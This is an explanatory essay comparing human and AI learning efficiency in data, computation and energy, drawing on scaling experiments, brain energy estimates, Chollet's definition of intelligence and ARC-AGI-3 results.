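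The researchers then increased weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, to as much as 30 times its usual strength, and larger networks kept improving. They also trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Networks with different random starts may learn different useful features of the same text, so the average can draw on more of them.

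| Method, with 200 million tokens | Lowest loss | Data needed by the basic method to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the text and enlarge the network | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Also use much stronger weight decay | 3.43 | 2.3 times as much |
| Also average many networks | 3.17 | 5.2 times as much |

The last two losses are estimates for unlimited networks. The best ensemble the researchers actually trained had five networks, and it matched the basic method given 3.75 times as much data. A single small network trained partly on text written by an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the improvement from ensembling, so most of the gain doesn't require a huge final model.

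Later results suggest there is more to gain. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that an ensemble trained on 100 million tokens matched a standard model trained on a billion. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), networks could use more repetitions when researchers updated the weights after smaller batches of text and split the documents differently on each pass. However, *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that larger networks overfit repeated text faster, though strong weight decay reduced this overfitting by about 70%.

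We can't simply multiply these savings by the factor of 8.5 from the Chinchilla law, because the basic method in the table already includes larger networks. The results show that the law sets no firm limit on what networks can learn from a given amount of text, but the savings are still far too small to close a gap of 50,000 times or more.

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (Gwern, 2024) goes further and proposes that the brain may be an enormous network that learns from little data, using large updates and strong pressure against memorizing. Today's language models, by contrast, are fairly small networks trained on enormous amounts of text. This difference would help explain why people forget most of what they read, while a language model can sometimes recite a page after seeing it once. Gwern also mentions a theory that sleep shrinks the brain's connections, which would make sleep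 a kind of weight decay. Researchers could test the proposal by training networks with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps. Gwern rates the idea as "unlikely", and networks of a billion parameters are too small for their results to confirm it.

Patel and Gwern also both face the problem that the law gives the amount of data a network needs to reach a given loss, not the amount a learner needs to reason or plan as well as a person. These two amounts may differ greatly. Even GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than people do, as Gwern notes, although people are far more capable in other ways.

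### Practicing in the imagination

A person can think through an action before trying it. A program can do something similar if it has a world model, a network that predicts the result of each possible action. It can then practice on the predictions instead of in the real environment.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) used this method in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* to train Dreamer 4 to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft. The player has to gather wood, make a series of tools and dig for ore. This takes an experienced person about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

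Dreamer 4 never played the real game during training. It used 2,541 hours of recorded human play to learn first to predict what happens next, and then to imitate the players. After that, it improved by trial and error inside its own predictions. In 1,000 one-hour test games, it made a stone pickaxe in more than 90%, made an iron one in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. An earlier program, which only imitated players, had about 100 times as much video and rarely got further than making sticks.

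Much of what the world model learned came from video alone. When only 100 hours of the recordings included the players' mouse and keyboard actions, it predicted the effects of actions 85–100% as well as when all the recordings included them, depending on the measure. People also learn a lot by watching others, without knowing exactly which muscles the others are using.

Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of people who already knew how to play Minecraft, which is about 159 days of play at 16 hours a day. It still found a diamond in only 7 of 1,000 games. An earlier version, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), found diamonds without any human recordings, but it practiced for up to 100 million steps in the real game.

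It is also unclear whether imagined practice should count as data. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on AI safety and the brain, argues that it should when we compare machines with people. Someone replaying a chess game in their head takes in little new information, so the replay takes time they could have spent on real experience, whereas a computer can play thousands of imagined games between two real ones. This argument would be weaker if the brain rehearsed unconsciously and much faster than real life, but Byrnes finds that implausible.

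World models may therefore explain how a learner could get more from each hour of experience, but they probably don't explain the whole difference in data. Waymo already trains its driving software in simulation, and the software has still driven many more miles than any teenager.

### Innate rewards

A learner also needs goals. Adam Marblestone argued on Patel's podcast that the goals evolution gave the brain's learning system matter more than its other settings. Hunger, pain, curiosity and the wish for approval influence what a child pays attention to and tries again.

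A drive can take less information to describe than a trained network's parameters. A rule that makes new experiences rewarding would take up little of the genome, yet it could direct years of exploration. The proposed tendency of infants to notice things that move other things would work similarly.

Rewards for novelty have helped machines with games such as Private Eye, where points are rare and EfficientZero V2's planning was not enough. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57, which received extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score in all 57 games of the usual Atari set, including Private Eye. The extra reward made the hard games solvable, but learning was still slow and took billions of frames of play.

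That result is consistent with a limited role for innate rewards. A good drive can lead a learner to useful experience, but other factors affect how much the learner gains from it. The social drives that might matter most for language are also the hardest to specify, and no experiment has yet shown how much data they would save.

### An algorithm nobody has found

Byrnes thinks the main cause is that the brain learns by a better algorithm than any we know. People keep learning throughout life, and the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer. Byrnes's best evidence is that nobody can train a good driver by giving a known algorithm 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, followed by 30 hours of driving practice. If this were possible, Byrnes argues, companies would have done it, because it would be much easier than what they do now.

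One reply is that the resulting network might be too big for a car's computer or too expensive to train. That would explain why companies have not sold such a system, but not why no research group has demonstrated one.

Gwern doubts that the brain has a better learning algorithm, for different reasons. Researchers have proposed biologically plausible learning rules since 1949, and in Gwern's assessment none works better than the gradient-based method that networks use now. The human brain also looks much like a scaled-up version of other primates' brains, with no sign of a new mechanism. But both points are compatible with Byrnes's view, because the brain may use a rule that no one has proposed, and other primates might have the better algorithm too.

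*Comparing Supervised Learning Dynamics* (Huber et al., 2024) reports a more direct test, which tracked how people and networks learned the same task. The networks needed about as little data as people. However, people could apply what they learned to new examples right away, while the networks first learned things specific to the training examples and only later generalized. This partly supports Byrnes, because it suggests that people and networks learn differently, but it also suggests that the difference in method need not make networks require much more data.

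### Choosing what to learn from

In pretraining, a model learns from whatever text its developers have collected, whereas a child can choose what to learn from by asking a question, picking up a toy or looking behind a door. Choosing examples this way is called active learning, and it can greatly reduce the amount of data a learner needs.

Imagine a machine with a dial that has 1,024 settings. It works at every setting from some point upwards, and a learner has to find that point. If the learner always tests the middle of the remaining possibilities, each result rules out half of them, and ten tests are enough. If the settings come at random, the learner has to wait for the two on either side of the boundary to turn up, which takes about 1,500 tests on average. A teacher who knows the answer can show the learner just those two.

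Children make fewer such savings in real life, because they are not very good at choosing their experiences. Gwern notes that they may watch the same video hundreds of times and often explore a new game almost at random. As a child, Gwern spent weeks making Mario jump into the first pit to hear the sound effect. But repetition isn't necessarily a waste, since Kim and colleagues' networks did best after seeing the same text 8 to 16 times.

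Choice alone also does not make current models learn quickly. In reinforcement learning, a model gets feedback on its own mistakes but still needs many attempts at each task. However, the model does not usually decide which tasks would teach it the most, and a good teacher helps with that decision.

The order of lessons seems to matter less. Rubruck and colleagues found that starting with a simple rule and gradually adding exceptions helped both people and small networks. But entries to the BabyLM challenge have gained little from arranging their text from easy to hard, and children learn much of their first language without a planned sequence of lessons.

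Another proposal is that learning through a body explains the difference. The evidence from machines is weak so far. Gwern notes that training on robot data had not improved models' performance at other tasks. Robots, however, have benefited from models trained on text. But current networks might be bad at learning from bodily experience.

### Whether the difference is mostly an illusion

In 2026, some writers argued that most of the difference disappears in a fair comparison. People bring years of knowledge and sensory experience to a new task, and their brains are much larger than today's models. Developers also had little reason to use less data while text was easy to get. On this view, known methods such as world models, replay and better rewards could remove most of the remaining difference, though they usually require more computation. One such method, training on cellular automata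 before text, also reduced computation.

Patel's best answer is that the difference remains after pretraining. If models need so much data mainly because they start from nothing, then once they have read trillions of tokens they should learn new skills about as easily as an educated person. But data companies still advertise for experts in one narrow skill after another, such as turning old documents into polished Word files, drafting papers for company mergers and writing sample market research. A person can also learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work.

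An extra thousand examples may be worth paying for even if they improve a model only slightly, so the amount of data developers buy doesn't show the least a model could learn from. Kim and colleagues' experiment with mathematics is more informative, because they started with a pretrained model from Meta and compared different ways of training it further. The usual method reached an average of 39% on three mathematics tests after 73 billion tokens. With smaller batches, repeated text and an ensemble of eight models, the average was 41% after 4 billion tokens. Much of the data that models use to learn a new skill may therefore be unnecessary.

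Still, 4 billion tokens is about 15 times as much language as a person encounters by age 18, and many of the problems were at school level. A different starting point cannot easily explain this difference, since the model had already been trained on far more text than any student has read. Patel's argument therefore holds for skills a model has to store in its weights, but it is weaker for skills the model can learn in context.

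### Experiments that could separate the causes

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparisons in which several things differ at once. A person and a language model have different starting points, sizes, learning methods and experiences, so even if we measured precisely how much data each learner needs, we could not tell which of these differences matters. To find out, researchers would have to change one at a time.

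| Proposed cause | Possible experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved starting point | Evolve a small genome on many tasks, then teach its networks unrelated ones | The networks learn the new tasks faster, even if they start no better |
| Size | Train networks of up to trillions of parameters on 100 million words, adjusting weight decay for each size | The data needed keeps falling, well beyond a factor of ten |
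| Innate rewards | Give identical networks different drives and the same hours in a rich environment | Some drives greatly improve later learning on tasks that do not reward them |
| Learning algorithm | Keep the network's size, starting knowledge and examples the same, but change how it learns | One method needs far fewer examples and still remembers them later |
| Choice of experience | Let one learner choose its examples, and give identical learners either the same examples or random ones | The learner that chooses needs the fewest examples |

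The causes may also work together. Three causes that each reduced the data needed by a factor of ten would reduce it by a factor of a thousand if their effects multiplied, although none would look sufficient alone. Some changes may even make performance worse by themselves. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, adding parameters eventually made the networks worse unless the researchers also increased weight decay. An experiment that changed only the size of the network would have missed most of the benefit of a larger one, so researchers will need to test some of these changes in combination too.

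## Computation and energy

Some methods that let networks learn from less data, such as averaging many networks or practicing inside a world model, use more computation. We can measure that computation in operations (single pieces of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers), in energy, or in money, which pays for chips, buildings, staff and profit as well as electricity. These measures do not always grow at the same rate. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the number of operations in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year. Their power demand has grown only 2.2-fold a year, because newer chips need less energy per operation and the runs last longer.

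Training a model happens once and uses much more energy than producing a single answer afterwards. A human brain uses about the same power whether the person is learning, answering a question or daydreaming.

### Twenty years of a brain and one training run

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Over 20 years, that comes to

$$0.02\ \text{kW} \times 24 \times 365 \times 20 \approx 3{,}500\ \text{kilowatt-hours}$$

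An average American household uses about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), so a human brain uses about as much energy in 20 years as a household does in four months.

The brain's operations are much harder to count, because neurons don't add and multiply numbers the way a chip does. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) instead asked how many operations a second would be enough for a computer with the right software to do any mental task a person can. Carlsmith, a philosopher, consulted more than 30 experts and relied mostly on counting signals. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and a typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce each signal's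 effect, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second would be enough. The central estimate is 10¹⁵, which gives about 6 × 10²³ operations over 20 years.

The range covers a factor of 10,000 because the uncertainties multiply: a factor of ten for the number of synapses, another ten for how often neurons fire, and a hundred for the operations per signal. The last is the hardest to narrow down because nobody knows how much of a neuron's behavior matters for thinking. One very detailed model of a single neuron would imply about 10²¹ operations a second for the whole brain, and Carlsmith gives less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than that. If many neurons do redundant work, fewer than 10¹³ might be enough. The estimate is also not a minimum, because a better design than the brain's might do the same tasks with fewer operations.

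For comparison, the largest training run in Epoch AI's records is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025.

| | Brain, 20 years | Grok 4, final training run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy (kilowatt-hours) | 3,500 | 310 million | 88,000 |
| Operations, low estimate for the brain | 6 × 10²¹ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 80,000 |
| Operations, central estimate | 6 × 10²³ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 800 |
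| Operations, high estimate | 6 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 8 |

On the central estimate, Grok 4's training took 800 times as many operations as the brain, and each operation took about 110 times as much energy. Multiplied together, these give the factor of 88,000. On the low estimate, the brain uses about as much energy per operation as the data center did, and almost all of the difference comes from the number of operations. So we can't tell from the energy figures alone whether people have more efficient hardware or a more efficient way of learning.

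The figures for Grok 4 are uncertain too, because Epoch AI based them partly on vague public statements from xAI. They include cooling and other equipment, which brought the total energy to more than twice what the chips alone used. The human counterpart is arguably the rest of the body, and counting the whole person, at roughly 100 watts, lowers the energy ratio to about 18,000. On the other hand, developers use most of their research computing for experiments and abandoned models. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs took less than a quarter of research computing at OpenAI and two Chinese companies. Models newer than Grok 4 have probably needed more computation as well.

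Epoch AI estimates that the run cost $490 million. At 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would account for $25 million to $62 million of that. Most of the money went toward using the chips.

### Why brains use so little energy

Brains save energy partly by keeping most of their neurons quiet. To send a signal, a neuron lets charged atoms flow through its membrane and then uses energy to pump them back, so a brain that sends few signals saves a lot of energy. A typical chip, by contrast, switches billions of times a second, and a simple network uses all of its parameters for every token. Many large language models now save energy much as brains do, by using only part of the network for each token.

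The brain keeps memory and computation in the same place. The strength of a synapse stores what the brain has learned, and it also changes the signals passing through. In most computers, the memory is separate from the circuits that do the arithmetic, so moving data between them takes energy. A computer running a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, may have to move up to a terabyte of data to produce one token. Engineers reduce this waste by processing many users' requests together, so that each transfer serves all of them.

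These features help explain how a brain could use less energy per operation, but not why it might need fewer operations to learn. The number of operations depends on the same factors as the difference in data, such as the learning algorithm and the starting point.

### The cost of one answer

Models already use little energy to answer ordinary questions. IntuitionLabs reports a 2026 estimate by Oviedo and colleagues that a typical chatbot answer takes 0.31 watt-hours and a long reasoning answer takes 3.91. Mytton's *Energy use of AI inference* gives the lengths of these answers as about 300 and 5,000 tokens. Coding agents, which call a model many times in one session, use far more energy. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, Hausfather used one user's records to estimate a median of 0.6 kilowatt-hours per session, with a range of 0.25 to 1.2.

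| Task | Energy (watt-hours) | Time in which a brain uses as much |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot answer | 0.31 | 56 seconds |
| Long reasoning answer | 3.91 | 12 minutes |
| Session with a coding agent | 600 | 30 hours |

A 300-token answer is about 230 words long. An expert typist would need almost two minutes to type it, and in that time the typist's brain would use more energy than the model used to generate the answer.

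Unfamiliar problems can be far more expensive for a model than for a person. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the cost of running the model on a set of games that players have to figure out without instructions. At the highest effort setting, the whole set cost $17,332 when the model could keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and $26,098 when it had to rely on its own notes. The set contains 55 games, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), so the cost per game was about $315 or $475. People attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, or one every ten minutes. A brain uses 3.3 watt-hours in ten minutes, which would cost about 0.07 cents as electricity.

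The $315 is the price of a commercial service and the 0.07 cents is the price of raw electricity, so their ratio of almost half a million is not a like-for-like comparison. The foundation paid people $115 a session, or $12.78 per game, plus $5 for each game they completed. The model cost 25 to 37 times the basic pay per game.

We can only guess how much energy the cheaper run used. If each dollar bought as much electricity as it did in Grok 4's training, the run used about 200 kilowatt-hours per game, or 60,000 times as much as a brain. This estimate is probably too high, since OpenAI's prices also have to cover its other costs.

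More thinking made the runs cheaper overall. With reasoning turned off, the run that relied on notes cost $49,791, almost twice as much as at the highest setting, and the model did worse. Thinking before each move probably saved money by preventing many pointless moves. The menu example involves the same trade-off, in which some thought was worth the effort.

### Ten bits a second

People's actions carry very little information compared with what their senses take in. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behavior runs at about 10 bits a second, where one bit is the answer to a yes/no question with both answers equally likely. An expert typist produces two words a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is

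$$2\ \tfrac{\text{words}}{\text{s}} \times 5\ \tfrac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \tfrac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \text{bits per second}$$

Champions at memorizing random binary digits take in about 5 bits a second, and a person studying a Rubik's Cube before solving it blindfolded takes in about 12. The rates for reading and recognizing objects are higher, roughly 30 to 50 bits a second, so the figure of 10 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. By contrast, the light-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second.

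The rate counts only differences that affect the outcome of a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) gives the example of pressing a key, where the choice of key counts but the force does not. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei accepts the finding for conscious tasks but argues that including unconscious processes, such as those used in walking, could give much higher rates. Ten bits a second is therefore not the brain's computing speed. At Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ operations for every bit of behavior.

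The finding also affects the comparison between a child's eyesight and a model's training text. In raw bits, a 12-year-old's eyes have taken in about 15 times as much as 40 trillion tokens of text contain. But at 10 bits a second, the child has used only 2 billion bits in 200 million waking seconds, and the text contains 80,000 times as much.

Zheng and Meister argue that unconscious learning adds little to this total. Their example is kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose brains adapted to a narrower range of angles. Learning that the angles covered 40 degrees instead of 180 takes only about two bits. But this is unusually simple to learn. Someone who can recognize thousands of faces and objects must have stored much more than a few bits about how things look, so the amount people learn from sight probably lies between the two extremes.

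### Thinking time and reasoning tokens

A brain uses power at a fairly steady rate, so a person who thinks for twice as long uses about twice as much energy. A model also uses roughly twice as much energy when it writes twice as many tokens. Comparing thinking times with token counts can therefore show whether the problems that take more energy for people also take more for models.

In 2025, de Varda and colleagues compared reasoning models with people on seven kinds of reasoning task. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* reports that, in their study, DeepSeek-R1 wrote more tokens on both the individual problems and the kinds of task that took people longer. Five other models showed similar patterns.

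The September 2026 experiment in *Thinking effort aligns* tested 120 people on everyday stories. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The solver has to decide whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or Alec's phone rang during a performance. After adjusting for the length of the question, the correlation between the time people took and the number of tokens a model used ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models. Even the highest correlation accounts for only about 30% of the variation in people's times. Averaging many runs of the same model usually strengthened the correlation, since a single run can go off topic or repeat itself.

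People and models also failed on the same questions. When at least three-quarters of the models chose the wrong explanation, people were right only 49% of the time, about what guessing would give.

These results suggest that problems that are hard for people tend to be hard for models too, but, as several critics of the 2025 experiment pointed out, they don't show that people and models solve them in the same way. A longer road takes more time by both bicycle and car, although the two work differently. Token counts are also an imperfect record of reasoning, because models can sometimes benefit from writing meaningless filler. It is also unclear how much reasoning training contributes to the match. DeepSeek-V3, which had no such training, had a correlation of 0.20, not reliably lower than DeepSeek-R1's 0.33.

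### Training once and copying

A developer can train one model and copy it. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that developers can afford to be "ludicrously inefficient" in training because they spread the cost over billions of sessions. People, by contrast, each have to learn to read. They also can't do several conscious tasks at once, and Meister told Scientific American that almost nothing is known about why.

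The break-even point is the number of answers after which the model has used less energy in total than people would have used. If training takes energy *T*, each answer takes the model *m*, and a person would need *h* for the same answer, the number is

$$n = \frac{T}{h - m}$$

Suppose a question would take a person ten minutes, or 3.3 watt-hours of brain energy, and a model answers it for 0.3. With Grok 4's training energy,

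$$n = \frac{310 \times 10^{9}}{3.3 - 0.3} \approx 100\ \text{billion answers}$$

ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026. If each of them asked ten such questions a week, a service of that size would break even in about ten weeks. If the developer's other experiments quadrupled the energy used for training, it would take about 40 weeks.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the question needs a long reasoning answer at 3.9 watt-hours, the model uses more energy than the brain every time, and running more copies can't make up for that. If we count the person's whole body, ten minutes take about 17 watt-hours, and the model breaks even after 24 billion long answers. Using a chatbot also doesn't really save the person's energy, because their brain goes on using 20 watts for something else, so the model adds to total energy use.

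Measured in money, the break-even point comes much sooner. If ten minutes of a person's time cost $5 and the model's answer costs one cent, training that cost $490 million pays for itself after about 98 million answers. This explains why developers accept such inefficient learning. But on the ARC games, GPT-6 Astra cost $315 per game, compared with $17.78 per completed game for a person, so playing more games would have increased the loss. That may change quickly, because Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. At the slowest of these rates, the model's cost would fall below the person's in about 16 months.

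Copying a trained model spreads the data and energy used in training over more uses, but it doesn't reduce how much of either the model needs to learn. Copying helps most with skills that many people want and that stay useful for a long time. When only a few hundred people need a skill, or when it changes every few months, each trained model gets far fewer uses, and a person who can learn the skill in an afternoon has the advantage.

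## What tests can show about machine and human intelligence

Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned, and probably learns other difficult things well too. We can't conclude the same about a strong chess program. Its programmers may have built in much of its knowledge of the game, or it may have practiced on far more games than a person could play in a lifetime.

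Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, uses chess to argue that skill at a task doesn't measure a machine's intelligence. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can "buy" almost any level of skill for a machine that learns badly. Chollet instead defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. For a single task, a simplified version of the definition is

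$$\text{efficiency} \propto \frac{\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Generalization difficulty is how far the learner has to go beyond what it practiced. Priors are what it already knew about the task, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. The full definition averages over a range of tasks and accounts for the level of skill reached.

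If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after two hours and the other after 200, the faster learner is more intelligent by this definition. If the faster learner had already played a hundred similar games, we would have to know how much those games taught it before comparing the two. Nobody can calculate that exactly, because Chollet defines these quantities using Kolmogorov complexity, which cannot be computed. The definition therefore works better as a guide to designing tests than as a formula for scoring them.

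### Competence and performance

A failed test can be as misleading as a passed one. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows or can do, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. Babies stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on something, so they expect things to fall. Yet they drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, which may only be because they can't control their hands well.

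A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but that could be because their vocal tracts are unsuited to English. Researchers therefore tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

Firestone recommends treating machines with the same care, sometimes by giving them a human limit. Tiny changes to a photograph that people don't notice can make a network mistake a cat for a dog. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and searched for changes that still fooled the networks. These changes gave the cat doglike features, and people who saw the picture only briefly also called it a dog.

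Researchers can also test people under a constraint that a machine faces. Some networks confidently label certain patterns of noise as objects such as crossword puzzles, but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such a list, people picked the network's label more often than chance.

Sometimes each learner needs its own version of the task. People can recognize an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks below a critical size, when their accuracy drops sharply. Networks' accuracy fell gradually on patches that researchers had chosen by testing people, which looked like a basic difference in how people and networks see. When other researchers chose patches by testing the networks, the networks' accuracy also dropped sharply.

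One difference remained after all of these checks. Nine convolutional networks could hardly learn to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still near chance after a million. This was a limit of particular networks, since Tartaglini and colleagues later found that pretrained vision transformers generalized better on same-different tasks than convolutional networks trained from scratch.

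### Human-centered bias

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that researchers usually apply the distinction between performance and competence to language models in only one direction. Researchers suspect that a right answer came from a trick, as some did on ConceptARC, but take a wrong answer as proof that the model lacks the ability.

Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models on sentences with several clauses nested inside one another. The people, unlike the models, had received instructions, practice and feedback. The models did as well as people or better when Lampinen added a few examples to their input.

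Another dispute concerned letter puzzles, such as working out how to change MNO if ABC changes to ABE. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse when the puzzles used a scrambled alphabet, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which those models did badly.

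Millière and Rathkopf also criticize researchers who dismiss a successful method because people don't use it. A network that adds by rotating numbers around a clock is competent at addition if its method works for sums outside its training data. They accept human abilities as a starting point for studying machines, but not as a requirement for them. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner (2019) adds that critics often compare machines with an idealized person who makes few of the mistakes real people make.

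If a defender can always blame a machine's failure on something else the test required, we risk letting nothing count as evidence against the machine's competence. Such explanations therefore need testing too. If counting is the obstacle, for example, models should solve the scrambled puzzles once they have a tool that counts for them. Even if the explanation is right, an ability that appears only under ideal conditions is of little use to someone who depends on the machine in ordinary ones.

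### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the set of games that GPT-6 Astra played at a cost of hundreds of dollars each, is meant to measure something close to efficiency in Chollet's sense. Chollet helped design it. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and the player can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

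The designers tried to make prior knowledge as unhelpful as possible. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the games rely only on core knowledge, such as expectations about objects, simple geometry and physics, and contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures such as keys. The designers also compared games in pairs and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

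About ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. ARC Prize therefore describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, which is true of people as a group but not of each person. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games. Everyone who tried one of these games finished it, but only two of the 14 people who tried another did. The private games, which determine the official scores, are harder.

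A model's score on a level depends on how many actions it took, *a*, and how many a typical successful person took, *h*:

$$\text{level score} = \min\!\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

| Model's actions when the person took 10 | Level score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 4% |
| 100 | 1% |

Official tests stop a model after it takes five times as many actions as people do, so it gets nothing for a level that would take it more actions than that. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, a model that matches people on the first level and then gets stuck scores 6.7%. Thinking doesn't count as an action, however long it takes.

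Originally, *h* was the second-lowest number of actions among the people who completed the level. In April 2026, ARC Prize changed it to the median, because one person's lucky early choice could set a standard that good play could not reach. Suppose five people complete a level in 10, 12, 15, 20 and 30 actions. A model that takes 15 would have scored (12/15)² = 64% under the old rule, but scores 100% under the new one.

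ARC Prize reports that this change to the human standard and a higher limit on level scores together raised models' scores by only about half a percentage point. But models were completing so few levels at the time that the human standard hardly affected their scores. The change could matter more for a model that completes every level.

### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

The table combines the scores at the release of the games with later ones from ARC Prize's *Results*.

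| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, keeping only its own notes | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, keeping its hidden reasoning | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

Some of the early failures came from rules that fit the first level of a game but not the second. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions. In its written reasoning, the model treated a click as a way to teleport its character, which was wrong but happened to work. The second level required matching and pushing shapes, and the model kept applying the wrong rule until it failed.

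GPT-6 Astra's two scores in September came from the same model. OpenAI's software kept the model's hidden reasoning and condensed long histories. Even with reasoning turned off, the software raised the score from 35% to 97%.

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far in attributing the higher score to the harness, the software that connects the model to the game, because the model still had to work out each game. People also remember what they were thinking one move ago, so the higher score arguably comes from the fairer comparison. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score, though it originally planned to keep harnesses out of its official results.

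Harnesses can also supply part of the solution. The harness in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened in the game, and use it to plan. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13% to 95%, although part of the gain may come from replaying games with low scores and keeping the better result. The model evidently had much of the competence it needed, but people supplied the procedure for using it.

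The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet rejects harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to all of a developer's customers.

With its reasoning preserved, Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, even though the median leaves out people who failed the level. ARC Prize had predicted that the number of actions would still distinguish people from machines once machines could finish the games. Instead, leading models tended either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people. However, ARC Prize paid people extra for finishing games, not for using fewer actions, and trying a key takes a person almost no effort. People might have used fewer actions if they had had a reason to be careful.

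Astra therefore learned these games very efficiently. But under Chollet's definition, we also have to count what it already knew, and its training included far more text and code than any person encounters. ARC-AGI-3 limits which knowledge is useful but does not measure how much of it each player has. Developers may also train models on similar games. Gemini 3 once used the earlier ARC puzzles' standard color code in its reasoning without being told it, which suggests that its training included many such puzzles. Keeping the test games private reduces this problem but cannot eliminate it.

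ARC Prize does not call Astra a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals that much of the real world lacks. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result impressive but says the key question is how robust the ability is.

### Children and a network learn the same categories

In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (Qiu and Leong, 2026), 24 children aged five to seven and a convolutional network learned invented categories, such as "modi", from the same pictures. Size, shape or surface pattern determined which objects belonged. Each learner saw six pairs of objects, with labels on one, three or all six pairs, and then classified 12 new objects. Few features varied in closely matched pairs apart from the one that mattered, while loosely matched pairs had other features that could mislead the learner.

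The table gives the average accuracy across the three amounts of labeling. Guessing would give 50%.

| What defined the category | Children, close match | Network, close match | Children, loose match | Network, loose match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 86% | 90% | 55% | 100% |
| Shape | 97% | 67% | 88% | 58% |
| Pattern | 98% | 82% | 79% | 88% |

Averaged over all conditions, the children scored 84% and the network 81%, so they look almost the same on overall score. But a researcher who tested only shape would conclude that children learn much better, and one who tested only size would conclude the opposite. Extra labels also helped the network more than the children. On shape with closely matched pairs, the network's score rose from 53% with one labeled pair to 80% with six, while the children already scored 100% with one.

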